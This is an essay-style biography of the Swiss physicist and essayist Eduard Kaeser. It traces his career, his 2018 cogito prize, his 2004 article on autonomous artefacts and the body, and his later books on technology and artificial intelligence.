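# Eduard Kaeser: Swiss physicist, teacher and essayist on technology and AI

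## Who is Eduard Kaeser, and how did he become an essayist?

Eduard Kaeser, born in Bern in 1948, is a Swiss physicist and philosopher who taught at a secondary school until 2012 and writes essays and books about science and technology. His work relevant to artificial intelligence includes a 2004 academic article about machines that seem to act by themselves and a later book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen* (Artificial Intelligence and Smart Machines), which the Basel publisher Schwabe Verlag advertises with the question of what AI changes in us. Almost all of his work is in German.

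Most of the record of Kaeser's life goes back to Kaeser himself. The fullest account is his own short *CV Eduard Kaeser*, which is undated but must come from about the middle of 2018, since the latest article it lists is from May of that year and it lists a book as due that autumn. The cogito foundation, a Swiss body that promotes exchange between the humanities and the natural sciences, published the CV when it awarded him a prize, and the foundation's own biographical remarks follow it closely. *Kaeser, Eduard 1948-*, a record in the German bibliographic database for theology IxTheo, gives the same year and place of birth but cites Wikipedia as its source, so it does little to confirm them.

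### From physics to the philosophy of science

Kaeser studied theoretical physics, then the history of science and philosophy, at the University of Bern. The CV has no dates for these studies, but in his lecture on receiving the prize, *Naturwissenschaftliche Halbbildung* (Half-Education in the Natural Sciences), Kaeser (2018) said that he had begun physics almost fifty years earlier, which means around 1970. He remembered a "68er-Brise" (a breeze of 1968) blowing through the sciences, and students who read philosophers, historians, sociologists and ethnologists alongside the physicists. Among the authors he named were Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that science moves through revolutions in which its own standards change, Paul Feyerabend, who denied that any single method governs it, and Ludwik Fleck, a physician who had described how scientific facts take shape within communities of researchers.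 Kaeser said the students were excited by the sense that a whole picture of science was giving way.

Kaeser was recalling this half a century later, in a lecture where he had just spent several minutes criticising a scientist and wanted to show that he was no enemy of science. Still, the recollection fits his later studies. He went on to study what physicists do when they claim to know something, and he took his doctorate in the same area.

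Kaeser describes his doctorate as one in philosophy from the faculty of natural sciences, with a thesis called "Fortschritt und Verdrängung" (Progress and Displacement). Bern's science faculty still has the word "philosophical" in its full German name because the natural sciences once belonged to the faculty of philosophy. Its doctorate is the Dr. phil. nat., the degree listed after Kaeser's name in the cogito foundation's prize ceremony programme, *Öffentliche Preisverleihung «cogito-Preis 2018»* (2018). So he holds a scientist's title for philosophical work. His account doesn't include the thesis's year, supervisor or exact subject. The title is also ambiguous, because *Verdrängung* can mean the displacement of one thing by another or, in psychology, the repression of something one would rather not know, and either meaning would fit with "progress".

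After his doctorate, Kaeser worked for a time at the University of Bern, as a temporary lecturer and at its Koordinationsstelle für Allgemeine Ökologie, an office that brought environmental questions into teaching and research across the faculties. He also wrote a second thesis, "Der Fremde, das Tier, der Automat" (The Stranger, the Animal, the Automaton). A second thesis is the usual basis for the Habilitation, the qualification that German-speaking universities traditionally require for a professorship. Kaeser never submitted his because the professor supervising it died.

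That explanation rests on one line in Kaeser's CV. He does not name the professor or say whether he looked for another supervisor, so it is uncertain whether the death alone kept him from an academic career. Without the Habilitation, he could not take the usual route to a professorship, and the manuscript had no readers until he worked part of it into a book, *Artfremde Subjekte* (roughly, Subjects of an Alien Kind), in 2015. The thesis title groups the machine with the foreigner and the animal, which shows that Kaeser was thinking about automata as a philosophical subject while he was still aiming for a university post.

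### A teacher who published

Kaeser earned his living teaching physics and mathematics at a Gymnasium, the Swiss secondary school that prepares pupils for university. He, his publisher and the cogito foundation all give those subjects. Some descriptions call him a philosophy teacher, an easy mistake because he has a doctorate in philosophy and writes philosophical essays. He held the post until 2012, the year he turned 64, and the foundation's press release mentions his retirement. His starting date is less certain. The foundation's president said his long years of school teaching came after his doctorate, so they may have partly overlapped with his work at the university.

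Kaeser was publishing and lecturing before he retired from teaching in 2012, although the biographical note in Schwabe Verlag's *Die Erde ist eine Keimträgerin* (2021) (The Earth Is a Germ Carrier), a sheet advertising his book on the pandemic, dates both activities from his retirement. He lists three books from before 2012, the first of which, *Der Körper im Zeitalter seiner Entbehrlichkeit* (The Body in the Age of Its Dispensability), appeared in Vienna in 2007. He also lists about fifteen articles from 2008 to 2011, and that list starts in 2008 because he chose to cover only the previous ten years. The 2004 article is older still. In February 2009 he had an essay on Google and what technology makes of people in *Merkur*, a German monthly that has been one of the main publishers of long intellectual essays since the 1940s. His talks from this period include one in November 2011 on teaching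 in the age of Web 2.0, at another Gymnasium, in Liestal near Basel.

The publisher's version is partly right, though. For 2008 to 2011, the CV lists two articles in the daily *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and two in its Sunday edition, while for 2017 alone it lists eleven in the daily. Kaeser selected the articles himself and may have favoured recent work, but a difference of that size probably reflects a real change. Retirement seems to have turned him from a teacher who published steadily into something close to a regular newspaper columnist.

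Kaeser's most important outlet is the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a Zurich daily of liberal and conservative leanings with readers across the German-speaking countries. Its culture pages have long given space to scholars writing for a general public. He has also written for the *Wochenzeitung* (WOZ), a left-wing Zurich weekly, for *Die Zeit*, the large Hamburg weekly, and for two regional dailies, the *Aargauer Zeitung* and Bern's *Der Bund*. His longer pieces appeared in *Merkur* and in *Scheidewege*, a German yearbook devoted to sceptical thinking. His CV lists work in nearly every volume of *Scheidewege* from 2008 to 2018. He rarely writes for academic journals, though he published an English article on kitsch and popular science in *Public Understanding of Science* in 2013. Online, he has written for Journal21, a Swiss magazine founded by experienced journalists, and he keeps a blog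 called "Philosofaxen", subtitled "Subaktuelle Aktualitäten", which might be translated as "sub-topical topicalities".

Kaeser wrote on a mix of subjects from the start. He sorts his articles under five headings: the natural sciences with mathematics and medicine, technology, big data, philosophy, and society with economics. The first heading alone includes string theory, the intelligence of plants and what it is like to be an octopus. By 2018, however, he described his interest as settled on what he calls anthropology in the age of the artificial. Anthropology here means the philosophical question of what a human being is, more than the study of particular peoples. He said he pursued it in an NZZ column series called "Conditio techno-humana", a play on words that adds technology to *conditio humana*, the Latin phrase for the human condition. The CV does not show which of his many NZZ articles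 belong to the series, or when it began.

### The cogito prize

Kaeser's newspaper work brought him his main public honour, the cogito foundation's 2018 cogito-Preis. In the speech that opened the ceremony, *Der «cogito-Preis 2018»* (2018), the foundation's president, Christof Aegerter, said the board had noticed Kaeser through the journalism he did on the side while teaching.

The cogito foundation awards the prize, worth 50,000 Swiss francs, every two years. It named Kaeser the ninth laureate in June 2018, in *«cogito-Preis 2018» geht an Dr. Eduard Kaeser, Philosoph und Physiker* (2018), and presented the prize on 5 October in the main hall of the University of Zurich. According to the foundation's *«cogito-Preisträger» 2002*, the prize originally honoured people who do research across disciplines, and the first winner was the psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer, for applying mathematical models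 of neural networks to phantom pain and schizophrenia. Later winners included people who explain science to the public, among them the columnist Reto Schneider in 2010, Derek Muller, who founded the YouTube channel Veritasium, in 2016, and Kaeser.

The cogito foundation's certificate, *«cogito-Preis 2018»* (2018), cites Kaeser's original ideas on the human condition in a technical world. It praises his clear accounts of how physics and philosophy influence each other, and his epistemological judgements on the present state of the sciences. It also cites his treatment of how people fare in a scientific and technical age and of their place in the network of nature and technology. It recognises his essays and books, and names *Die Welträtsel sind nicht gelöst* (The Riddles of the World Are Not Solved), from 2017, but does not include artificial intelligence among the reasons for the award.

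In his speech, Aegerter linked the choice to a worry about facts. He cited replication studies that could reproduce only 10 to 40 per cent of published results in biomedicine, psychology and the social sciences, depending on the study, and said he understood lay people who no longer knew what to believe. In his view, Kaeser's essays show what the natural sciences contribute to an understanding of the world and why the humanities are needed to put that contribution in context. He added that the foundation pursues exactly this aim. The award is therefore good evidence of Kaeser's standing as an interpreter of science for general readers, but weaker evidence of how specialists rate his philosophy, since the judges were looking for someone who shared their aims.

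In his lecture that afternoon, Kaeser argued with both of the camps he had spent his life between. The "half-education" in the title refers first of all to that of scientists. His example was an essay by Peter Atkins, a physical chemist at Oxford, on why only the natural sciences can answer the big questions. Atkins dismisses questions about the meaning and purpose of life as unwarranted extrapolations from human experience, unsupported by scientific evidence. He accepts questions about the make-up of the universe, life and consciousness as truly big because they can be investigated through observation, analysis and calculation. Kaeser replied that Atkins wrongly assumes there is a single scientific method. Molecular geneticists may borrow from quantum theory without sharing a procedure with quantum theorists, historians have their own methods and evidence, and physicists themselves dispute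 whether parts of string theory still count as science.

The reply is effective against Atkins's condescension towards sociology and psychology, which he had called half-sciences, but less so against his main claim. Someone could accept that the sciences have many methods and still hold that a question is bad if no evidence bears on it. Kaeser did not address that position in the lecture.

Kaeser was equally critical of the humanities side. In 1999 the English literature scholar Dietrich Schwanitz had published a bestseller on everything an educated person must know, deliberately leaving out the natural sciences. Kaeser thought that trading lists of required knowledge was pointless, and that research had in any case outgrown the division between the sciences and the humanities. His example was AI research, which he described as a patchwork of psychology, philosophy, neurology, mathematics,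 computer science and robotics in which no discipline claims precedence. He even had the impression that the most exciting philosophical problems now come up in robotics laboratories rather than philosophy seminars. But he held that anyone who wants to write on the ethics of AI, for example about Google's self-driving car, needs both some competence in computer science and a grasp of how ethical arguments work, just as an engineer has to be able to solve differential equations.

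He ended the lecture with what he called informed ignorance, the ability to know what one does not know at the current level of knowledge. He argued, much as a schoolteacher might, that search engines weaken this ability. People who can look everything up come to assume that the answer already exists somewhere and only has to be found, so they lose the habit of asking.

### Since 2018

Kaeser continued to write and speak after the prize. In 2020 he gave a talk at the Swiss National Library on the Swiss playwright Friedrich Dürrenmatt and modern physics, in *E wie Einstein. Die Dramaturgie des Zufalls* (E for Einstein: The Dramaturgy of Chance) (Kaeser, 2020). His book on the pandemic followed in 2021.

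He was still publishing in 2026, at the age of 77 or 78. On 6 March the NZZ published his article on genetic engineering in China and the "de-Westernisation" of research, which Kaeser (2026) also posted on his blog. The blog is less formal than his newspaper columns. On 12 March he posted a short German poem about spring, and later that month an essay in English defending abstractions as necessary for any political community larger than a tribe. Writing in English seems to be a recent habit. In January he had published another English essay, against what he calls the jargon of inevitability, talk that makes one future look necessary and hides the others. Kaeser (2026) opposed this jargon with the Austrian novelist Robert Musil's "sense of possibility", the capacity to think that what exists could also be otherwise. He wrote that the worst apocalyptic vision would be a humanity that had lost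 its imagination and did not even miss it.

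## How did a physics teacher come to write about machines?

Kaeser argued against talk of inevitability more than twenty years before his 2026 essay on the subject. He was still teaching when he published *Autonome Artefakte* (Autonomous Artefacts; Kaeser, 2004), a twenty-page article in the German sociology journal *Soziale Welt* in which he set out how he thinks people and machines belong together. He uses "autonomous artefact" to mean a made thing that appears to act by itself, such as a robot or a computer program, and in the subtitle he asks whether such artefacts are a test case for human autonomy.

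He starts from the way people hand over physical and mental work to machines and then speak loosely of automata that "decide", "plan" and "perceive". Some technologists even expect a robot species to displace humanity. The economist Wassily Leontief had grimly compared this to people replacing horses with tractors, who get rid of the horses rather than treat them better. Kaeser sides with neither the hopeful nor the apocalyptic forecasts. He is interested in what would be so special about humans if artificial systems could reproduce whatever makes us human.

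He calls this the real challenge of the autonomous artefact because it reverses the burden of proof. People once judged whether devices were good enough for human purposes, but now they have to show that they are better than the devices. Kaeser takes the idea of this reversal from the philosopher Günther Anders, who in the 1950s described a "Promethean shame" in which people come to see themselves as defective devices among other devices. Anders also spoke of humans deserting to the devices' camp.

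Kaeser grants that devices outdo people in many ways, but he attacks the "Vulgärdeterminismus" (vulgar determinism) of those who say the reversal cannot be stopped and who treat the cyborg as the next stage of evolution. He responds to the burden of proof by asking the more basic question of how people and devices are related, rather than by listing abilities that machines lack, a list that would get shorter with each invention.

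### Hammers, pens and computers

In what Kaeser calls the "classical" picture, the user is in full control of the tool. Someone picks up a hammer, drives in a nail and puts the hammer away. Without a person, the tools in the cellar are a "sleeping arsenal". Questions about competent or responsible use concern the user, hence the saying that a bad workman blames his tools.

Kaeser describes newer technologies as awake because they run without anyone holding them. In his comparison, the user of a slide rule moves its parts by hand and calculates with it, whereas the user of an electronic calculator operates it so that it calculates. He calls the newer relation between user and device "non-classical" rather than "post-classical" because he does not think it simply followed the classical one in time. The clock, for example, is centuries old, yet it already sets the pace of everyday life for people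 who are not looking at it.

Kaeser calls the relation between a person and a device "interference" and explains the term with physics. When two independent wave trains overlap, they form a single new pattern that can look entirely different from either. A person and a device likewise form a new pattern of behaviour, in which both can take on new roles. Writing with a fountain pen and editing text on a computer are different interferences, because each calls for different manual skills and makes the writer a different kind of user.

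Kaeser borrowed the term from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that every artefact carries a script and can draw a passer-by into its story. In a footnote he declines to adopt the theory behind it, Latour's "symmetrical" anthropology, which describes humans and things in the same terms. He doesn't explain why there, but the end of the article makes it fairly plain that he wants to keep a human subject in the relation between humans and things.

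The analogy has a weakness that a physics teacher would know. Waves that cross in an ordinary medium come out unchanged, but Kaeser claims that people do not.

That claim is his reply to an objection that sceptics about technology often hear, that anyone who dislikes a device can switch it off. Kaeser thinks no argument is more misleading, because switching off a device does not switch off the pattern of behaviour it has produced. People turn their cars, telephones and computers on and off much as they pick up and put down pliers, so they imagine they have the same control over the way of life that has grown up around these systems. He suggests asking whether a device that is off or out of sight is still somehow there, and awake. A hammer in a drawer is asleep, but a car in the garage is still awake, at least for someone who took a job and a house on the assumption of driving between them.

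### The pupil and the crashed computer

Kaeser's best example comes from his own job. Pupils sometimes handed in a large assignment late and said that their computer had crashed or that the file had vanished from the school server. He would answer that anyone who uses new media has to take suitable precautions, such as keeping a backup disk. He considered this no better an excuse than a broken pencil point or an empty pen.

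The pupils' reaction surprised him. They felt unfairly treated, and their complaint was partly about the computer. He gradually came to think they wanted him to see pupil and computer together as a new kind of working unit, and to divide the blame between the two. He calls this unit a *Körperschaft*, the normal German word for a corporate body, which contains *Körper*, the word for a physical body.

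This is one teacher's interpretation of some annoyed teenagers, who may simply have meant that the crash was outside their control. A pupil whose bus broke down also expects to be excused, and nobody concludes that pupil and bus form a unit. Kaeser's reading has some support, though, because a bus has no part in writing an essay, whereas the pupil wrote the essay on the computer and it existed nowhere else.

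He concludes only that people can now use the computer as an excuse, which makes it a "quasi-partner" they can blame. He declines to conclude that it is a moral or legal subject, although he notes that philosophers were already discussing the possibility. Courts still try the gunman rather than the gun, and in many cases of negligence it remains clear who was at fault.

Responsibility is much less clear in large technical systems. Kaeser imagines a breakdown in air traffic control where no single person made a mistake. The blame might fall on the software developers, the heads of the computing centres, the airline's executives, the politicians who approved the arrangements, or nobody in particular. He describes well how responsibility becomes hard to locate, but he gives no rule for dividing it. He also doesn't say whether he ever marked late work differently.

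When Kaeser grants a device subjectivity, he is describing how people deal with it. Someone who plays chess against a computer naturally feels that they are facing an opponent, not a heap of switches, just as one plays against a person and not against their neurons. Kaeser calls the present an age of advanced "techno-animism". In a parenthesis, he dismisses the idea that engineers could build in a "machine self" as an unfulfillable dream of roboticists, but he offers no argument for this in the article.

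### How a device becomes part of the body

Kaeser thinks people merge so readily with their devices because of *Einleibung*, or incorporation, the process by which a device in routine use comes to work like a part of the user's body. Here he acknowledges a debt to the American philosopher Don Ihde, who defines technology as a symbiosis of artefact and user within a human activity. This is Kaeser's favourite definition, and it means that the smallest unit of technology is always a device and a person together. Ordinary speech reflects this when people say "I drove in the nail" and leave out the hammer.

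Kaeser took the classic description of how people get used to objects from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A woman wearing a feathered hat keeps the feather clear of anything that might snap it, without calculating, because she feels where it is just as she feels where her hand is. For Merleau-Ponty, getting used to a hat, a car or a stick means settling into it or making it part of one's own body.

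Kaeser concludes from this that habit is a skill of the body, rather than explicit knowledge or mere reflex, and that users and their tools become part of each other.

The rest of the article builds on the second point. Debates about technology usually weigh benefits against risks, and Kaeser thinks they cover only half the subject because they deal with unforeseen consequences. He looks for ambiguities that are present as soon as a person picks up a tool.

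One of them is that using a device also means being used by it. What we call skill is an adaptation to the device. A fountain pen requires fine movements and a certain posture, while a computer reduces the hand to pressing keys. A driver must adapt to a whole traffic system, and Kaeser suggests that "heteromobility", being moved by something else, would be a more honest word than "automobility".

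Technology that extends a human ability also tends to replace it. A hammer extends the fist, but once a machine swings the hammer, the hand only has to press a button. In 1835 Andrew Ure, a champion of the factory system, openly wanted machines to replace skilled work because he considered skilled workers self-willed and hard to manage. Kaeser writes that machines relieve people of both effort and skills.

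Kaeser uses aviation as his model case. The first flying machines extended the body directly, with people flapping their arms and pedalling with their legs, and they failed. Flight succeeded once engines and aerodynamic lift replaced muscle. The pilot withdrew to the cockpit but still thought of himself as flying the aircraft, until automation began to turn him into an operator of equipment. Kaeser relies here on the French sociologist Victor Scardigli, who did a field study of aircraft automation. Scardigli described system designers who believed that they would in future own the knowledge of flying and that pilots would be their delegates on board.

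The wave analogy fits the last pair, strengthening and weakening, well because interfering waves can reinforce each other or cancel out. A microscope sharpens sight by narrowing it to one thin plane. The loss ends when the user looks up, and Kaeser accepts that simple instruments carry little risk of this kind. He worries about technologies that occupy so much of life that people rarely look up from them. In his account, online experience engages the eye and leaves the rest of the body idle.

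### Do we want what we can do?

All this could easily lead to the determinism that Kaeser set out to oppose. Other German thinkers had accepted it, including the philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who saw the sequence from tool to machine to automaton as a law, with people handing over more of their labour at each stage. Kaeser accepts such schemes as descriptions but not as laws. He says that the thoroughly technical surroundings of people in industrial countries are a boundary condition, which limits what can happen but doesn't determine it.

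Within those limits, being a subject means being able to choose. Genetic engineers promise that people will be able to rebuild themselves down to their genes, and designers promise a stroll through a virtual city in place of Bern or Berlin. Kaeser asks whether he wants to be able to do that at all. He proposes replacing the old guiding question, "Can we do what we want?", with "Do we want what we can do?" The old question suits a tool like the hammer, which was made for an existing purpose, while the new one is for inventions that arrive before most people have any use for them. He insists that asking it is part of technology itself, not a reflex against it.

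But Kaeser has already given a strong reason to think that the question comes too late. He adopts the American political theorist Langdon Winner's point that new technologies resemble laws. Most people in democracies chose fairly freely to buy a car or a computer. That freedom is greatest while the technology is new. Once it has spread, it shapes how everyone works, travels and communicates, and people can't do without it even though nobody forces them to use it. It may bind later generations too, which would seem to leave little to choose.

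Kaeser answers that when machines take over an ability, people become free to use it by choice. Well into the nineteenth century, Europeans walked because they had to. Trains, cars and aeroplanes then took over much of that movement, so people can now walk because they want to, and in a city walking has become one option among several. Similarly, pilots faced with automated counterparts began to insist again on manual skill and flying experience. Kaeser also cites Shoshana Zuboff, who had studied the computerisation of factories and offices and found that it could give workers' practical know-how a new importance. He takes from the philosopher Albert Borgmann the idea that people in a technical world can deliberately keep up activities that engage the body, such as making music, gardening or eating together.

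Kaeser defends a freedom that he describes as modest and calls the power to discriminate. It means keeping a balance between using a device and not using it, or at least keeping some notion of what not using it would be like. He excludes cases where technology keeps someone alive, since a patient in a coma cannot choose whether to be connected to the machine.

This preserves a different choice from the one Winner said was lost. A person in Bern can walk instead of taking the tram, but can't alone choose a city built without cars in mind, and Kaeser limits his claim about walking to dense urban areas. If technologies are like laws, the natural remedy is for people to decide on them together and early, but the article has little about who would do that or how. Kaeser comes closest when he mentions "co-invention", attempts to involve both designers and users in the automation of aircraft. He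 leaves open whether it can work, and he quotes Scardigli's complaint that consumers get asked about the colour of the packet and never about the heart of the system. People can also keep a notion of what it would be like to do without a device even when they have no choice left.

### Four postulates

Kaeser calls the whole project a critical anthropology of technology. He starts from the fact that people have bodies and asks what the relation between people and devices presupposes, whereas inquiry in this area usually looks at the effects of technology on people.

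For the closing statement he turns to the German philosopher Helmut Plessner, who held that humans are artificial by nature. An animal lives from its own centre, while a human being stands partly outside that centre, has to lead a life, and needs tools and culture to do it. Kaeser thanks an anonymous reviewer for pointing him to Plessner's anthropology and admits that he cannot do it justice. It gave his argument a frame, then, more than a starting point. He ends with four postulates:

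1. Any idea of a human being already includes artefacts, and human action bears their mark. Current technology makes it more important to stress the body's part in this. Kaeser reads Plessner's standing outside oneself as "excorporation", the moving of abilities out of the body and into devices.
2. Nobody gets outside themselves completely. However far technology takes people into a "second nature", they remain bodily beings there.
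3. The body is therefore an "emancipatory category", something to appeal to whenever anyone announces that technology is about to overcome it. Devices that take over our abilities also give them back, much as the telescope carried sight into space and made people reconsider their own place there.
4. Autonomous artefacts put an end to the idea of the sovereign user, but not to human autonomy. Interference is neither a promise nor a doom, and the body is the pivot of technical development and not its leftover.

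Kaeser answers the opening question in these postulates. A person does not have to outperform a machine, because each person lives as a particular body and cannot escape that fact. A device that reproduces one of a person's abilities does not diminish that ability. This is a good reply to Anders's shame, but a weaker one to the threat in Leontief's comparison, because the horses in it also had bodies.

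### From the body to the machine

The article's bibliography shows how Kaeser got to this point. His earliest piece listed there, from 2000, is "Der körpermündige Mensch", a coined phrase for a person who can speak for their own body. Thurneysen (2000) included it in *Der Leib* (The Body), part of a series on complementary medicine from Bern. "Die Last der Entlastung" (The Burden of Relief), on anthropology in a technical context, followed in 2001.

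Kaeser published two more pieces in 2002. In one, on devices and the body in the city, he first sketched the argument about walking. The other, "Der Mensch: Das Tier, der Automat" (The Human Being: The Animal, the Automaton), deals with the "coevolution" of people and machines and appeared in the quarterly of Zurich's society for natural research. Its title is very close to that of the Habilitation thesis he never submitted, so it may well have come out of that work, though this can't be confirmed because the thesis is undated.

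Kaeser had turned to technology by 2001, several years before his first book. He may have started earlier, since the bibliography lists only what he needed for this one article. He seems to have come to the subject through an interest in the body more than in computers.

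## What are his books and essays about, and how did AI become a main subject?

The body is also in the title of Kaeser's first book, *Der Körper im Zeitalter seiner Entbehrlichkeit*. It adapts the title of Walter Benjamin's 1930s essay on the work of art in the age of its technological reproducibility, which Kaeser adapted again for an essay on sport in 2008/09. His other early books range from popular science to multiculturalism and boredom. Only his most recent book has artificial intelligence in its title.

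| Year | Title | In English | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | *Der Körper im Zeitalter seiner Entbehrlichkeit* | The Body in the Age of Its Dispensability | Vienna |
| 2009 | *Pop Science* | | Basel |
| 2011 | *Kopf und Hand* | Head and Hand | Leipzig |
| 2012 | *Multikulturalismus revisited* | Multiculturalism Revisited | Basel |
| 2014 | *Trost der Langeweile* | The Consolation of Boredom | Zurich |
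| 2015 | *Artfremde Subjekte* | Subjects of an Alien Kind | Basel |
| 2017 | *Die Welträtsel sind nicht gelöst* | The Riddles of the World Are Not Solved | Zug |
| 2018 (announced) | *Der Mensch im Technozän* | The Human Being in the Technocene | Basel |
| 2021 | *Die Erde ist eine Keimträgerin* | The Earth Is a Germ Carrier | Basel (Schwabe) |
| 2025 (announced) | *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen* | Artificial Intelligence and Smart Machines | Basel (Schwabe) |

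The entries up to 2018 come from Kaeser's CV, which lists places and years but no publishers. Schwabe Verlag is in Basel, so the other Basel titles are probably Schwabe's too. The 2018 entry is the least certain because the book was still forthcoming when Kaeser listed it for that autumn. It may have come out as *Trojanische Pferde unserer Zeit* (Trojan Horses of Our Time) instead, but this is unconfirmed. A book published between 2018 and 2025 could also be missing, since the CV ends before then.

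Kaeser's two most recent books are volumes 72 and 87 of the series "Schwabe reflexe". Both are essay collections of fewer than 180 pages, and the e-books cost 18.50 francs each, so the series seems meant for general readers.

### Strangers, animals and microbes

*Artfremde Subjekte* links Kaeser's academic beginnings to his later writing on AI, because it contains part of his unsubmitted thesis on the stranger, the animal and the automaton, though he doesn't specify which part. In the year the book appeared, he also published an essay called "Wie ist es, ein Krake zu sein?" (What Is It Like to Be an Octopus?) in *Tierethik*, a journal of animal ethics. The title adapts a famous question that the American philosopher Thomas Nagel asked about bats in 1974. Nagel held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and that people cannot find out what this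 is by studying its body from outside. The same difficulty arises with machines, which, unlike octopuses, share no evolutionary history with us.

Schwabe Verlag describes the pandemic book as an argument that people watched large-scale climate change but culpably neglected microbes at the small scale. In this view, thinking ecologically means taking account of even the smallest organisms that share the Earth with us. The microbe also serves as a metaphor for the power of chance, the limits of what humans can manage, the "unknown unknown", and whatever people regard as foreign, invasive or dirty.

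According to its publisher, the pandemic book is about humans having to make room for something they had not taken into account. The AI book begins with humans losing their position in a similar way.

### From robots to algorithms

Kaeser gradually began writing about machines in his journalism. His CV lists 77 articles from about 2008 to 2018, not counting one duplicate. Of these, 27 are under the natural sciences and 22 are under technology and big data combined. He called the technology heading "Technik (inkl. Artficial [sic] Intelligence and all that)", so in 2018 he still treated AI somewhat informally, as a branch of a larger subject.

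The first article in that selection with a robot in its title is "Ecce Robot" (Behold the Robot), from 2010, in *Kultur & Technik*, the magazine of the Deutsches Museum in Munich. The title plays on "Ecce homo", Pilate's words when he presents Jesus to the crowd. "Der Mensch als Maschine" (The Human Being as Machine) followed in the NZZ in August 2011, and "Alan Turing und seine gefährliche Idee" (Alan Turing and His Dangerous Idea) in October 2012, the centenary year of the British mathematician's birth. The dangerous idea could be the single machine Turing described in 1936, which could carry out any computation, or his 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether they can pass for a person in conversation.

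Kaeser then wrote about machines more often. In 2014 he published "Den Stecker ziehen" (Pulling the Plug) in the NZZ and "Den Roboter feuern?" (Fire the Robot?) in the WOZ. "Eine App für das Gewissen" (An App for the Conscience) and "Supermathematiker aus Silizium" (Super-Mathematicians Made of Silicon) followed in 2015, and "Der gute Roboter" (The Good Robot) appeared in the 2015/16 volume of *Scheidewege*.

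His first listed article on big data is from August 2013, and five more had appeared by early 2017. Physics, the subject he taught, is the topic of several titles between 2010 and mid-2015, including "Märchenphysik" (Fairy-Tale Physics), but is hard to find in later ones. Kaeser chose the articles himself, so these counts reflect what he wanted to be known for in 2018 as much as what he had written.

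By 2017 he was writing about machines on a larger scale. In June the NZZ published "Auf der Schwelle zum 'Maschinozän'" (On the Threshold of the "Machinocene"). The word is modelled on "Anthropocene", the proposed name for a geological epoch shaped by humans, and Kaeser formed the "Technocene" of his announced 2018 book the same way. "Beherrschen uns Algorithmen wirklich?" (Do Algorithms Really Rule Us?) followed in November, the same month he gave a talk to a civil society association on whether digitalisation is rebuilding the human being.

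That was five years before the release of ChatGPT, in late 2022, made AI an everyday subject. Kaeser's interest in AI therefore predates ChatGPT, although he put artificial intelligence in the title of a book only after its release.

### The new Copernican turn

*Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen* contains, according to its subtitle, critical essays on "the new Copernican turn". In its announcement, the source used here for the book's contents, Schwabe Verlag compares the effect of smart machines with that of Copernicus taking the Earth out of the centre of the universe, after which people eventually had to understand themselves as inhabitants of one planet among several. According to the publisher, humans traditionally have the central perspective on what a human being is, but now they get to know themselves in the mirror of their own artefacts.

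The comparison starts with machines doing things that people once thought only human intelligence could do. One can conclude either that the machine is intelligent or that the task never required intelligence. Chess is the usual example, since many people regarded it as one of the highest forms of human thought until computers won, and as a matter of calculation afterwards. Either conclusion changes how people see themselves, so the publisher can write that machines force us to rethink intelligence, consciousness and personhood without first deciding whether machines have any of them.

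The publisher then asks whether we should "naturalise" smart machines, as a state naturalises foreigners, and deal with them "auf Augenhöhe" (at eye level). Kaeser had already described machines taking on the roles of partners, actors, quasi-persons, usurpers and possibly enemies in the opening lines of the 2004 article. He chose an epigraph from Plessner, who wrote, in effect, that people cannot run away from machines and go back to the fields, because neither side will release the other. Naturalising machines adds a political question, since citizens have rights and can be wronged.

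Kaeser seems to accept only part of the turn. According to the publisher, he exposes the appeal of seeing machines as conscious, which suggests that he wants people to learn about themselves from machines without treating the machines as fellow conscious beings. These positions are compatible, because people can learn a great deal about memory by building devices that store information, whether or not the devices remember anything.

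### Could a machine be conscious?

Explaining why people are tempted to ascribe consciousness to machines does not show that they are wrong. People are also tempted to ascribe it to dogs, and most philosophers think dogs are conscious. In 2004 Kaeser called the "machine self" an unfulfillable dream but gave no reason, and the publisher's description of the new book does not include one either.

In lecture slides for EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, Cucu (2023) separated three easily confused questions: whether AI could become conscious, whether it could think, and whether the human mind is a computer. The title of Kaeser's NZZ essay of March 2016, "Das Gehirn rechnet nicht" (The Brain Does Not Compute), makes a claim about brains. Someone could accept that claim and still believe that a computer might think or feel in its own way, much as aeroplanes fly without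 flapping their wings.

The slides also contain the best reply to Kaeser's 2004 remark, though it was not addressed to him. Cucu summarises the Australian philosopher David Chalmers as holding that ChatGPT does not clearly have much of what people commonly associate with consciousness, such as sensation and independent agency, but that one can easily imagine a more sophisticated program that does. Chalmers and Kaeser could agree about the chatbot of 2023, but they disagree about whether the gap is permanent. Anyone who thinks it is needs to explain what a program could never have.

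Part of the gap has since narrowed. AI agents in late 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they decide on the intermediate steps themselves. This is independent agency, at least in behaviour. It does little to settle whether they have sensations, and being able to imagine a conscious program does not prove that anyone can build one. Still, people who say the gap will never close now bear somewhat more of the burden of proof.

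Kaeser's claim was about selfhood, not performance, so new achievements by machines do not refute it in the way they refuted predictions that computers would never play chess or write a passable essay. The claim is also difficult to test, because no behaviour would count against it.

Kaeser's diagnosis of "techno-animism" fits people who play chess against a computer and unthinkingly treat it as an opponent. It fits less well with two other people Cucu cites. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, speculated that its algorithms might be "slightly conscious", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom believed that AI had begun to show small amounts of sentience. Both may be mistaken, and Sutskever was talking about his own company's products. But they know how these systems work and had thought about the question, so a critic has to answer their reasons as well as explain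 why the idea attracts people.

### Who has the last word?

The book also criticizes the fatalism that lets algorithms make the final decision. An algorithm can decide who gets a loan without being conscious, as long as an institution follows its output and the staff have stopped questioning it. Kaeser had opposed this kind of determinism since 2004.

His case is stronger here than on machine minds. People who believe that algorithms will decide anyway have little reason to object when one decides badly, so the belief can help make itself true. It is less clear who is able to object. A loan officer may have the authority to overrule a program, but the applicant may not even learn that one was used.

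According to Schwabe Verlag, the essays invite readers to think afresh about human beings and to shape the use of smart machines responsibly, with neither faith in technology nor cultural pessimism. This description leaves open what responsible use requires, and of whom. The closest Kaeser comes to a test in his own words is still his 2004 question of whether we want what we can do. By that test, a bank, for instance, would consider whether it wants a program to make its lending decisions before considering how accurate the program is.
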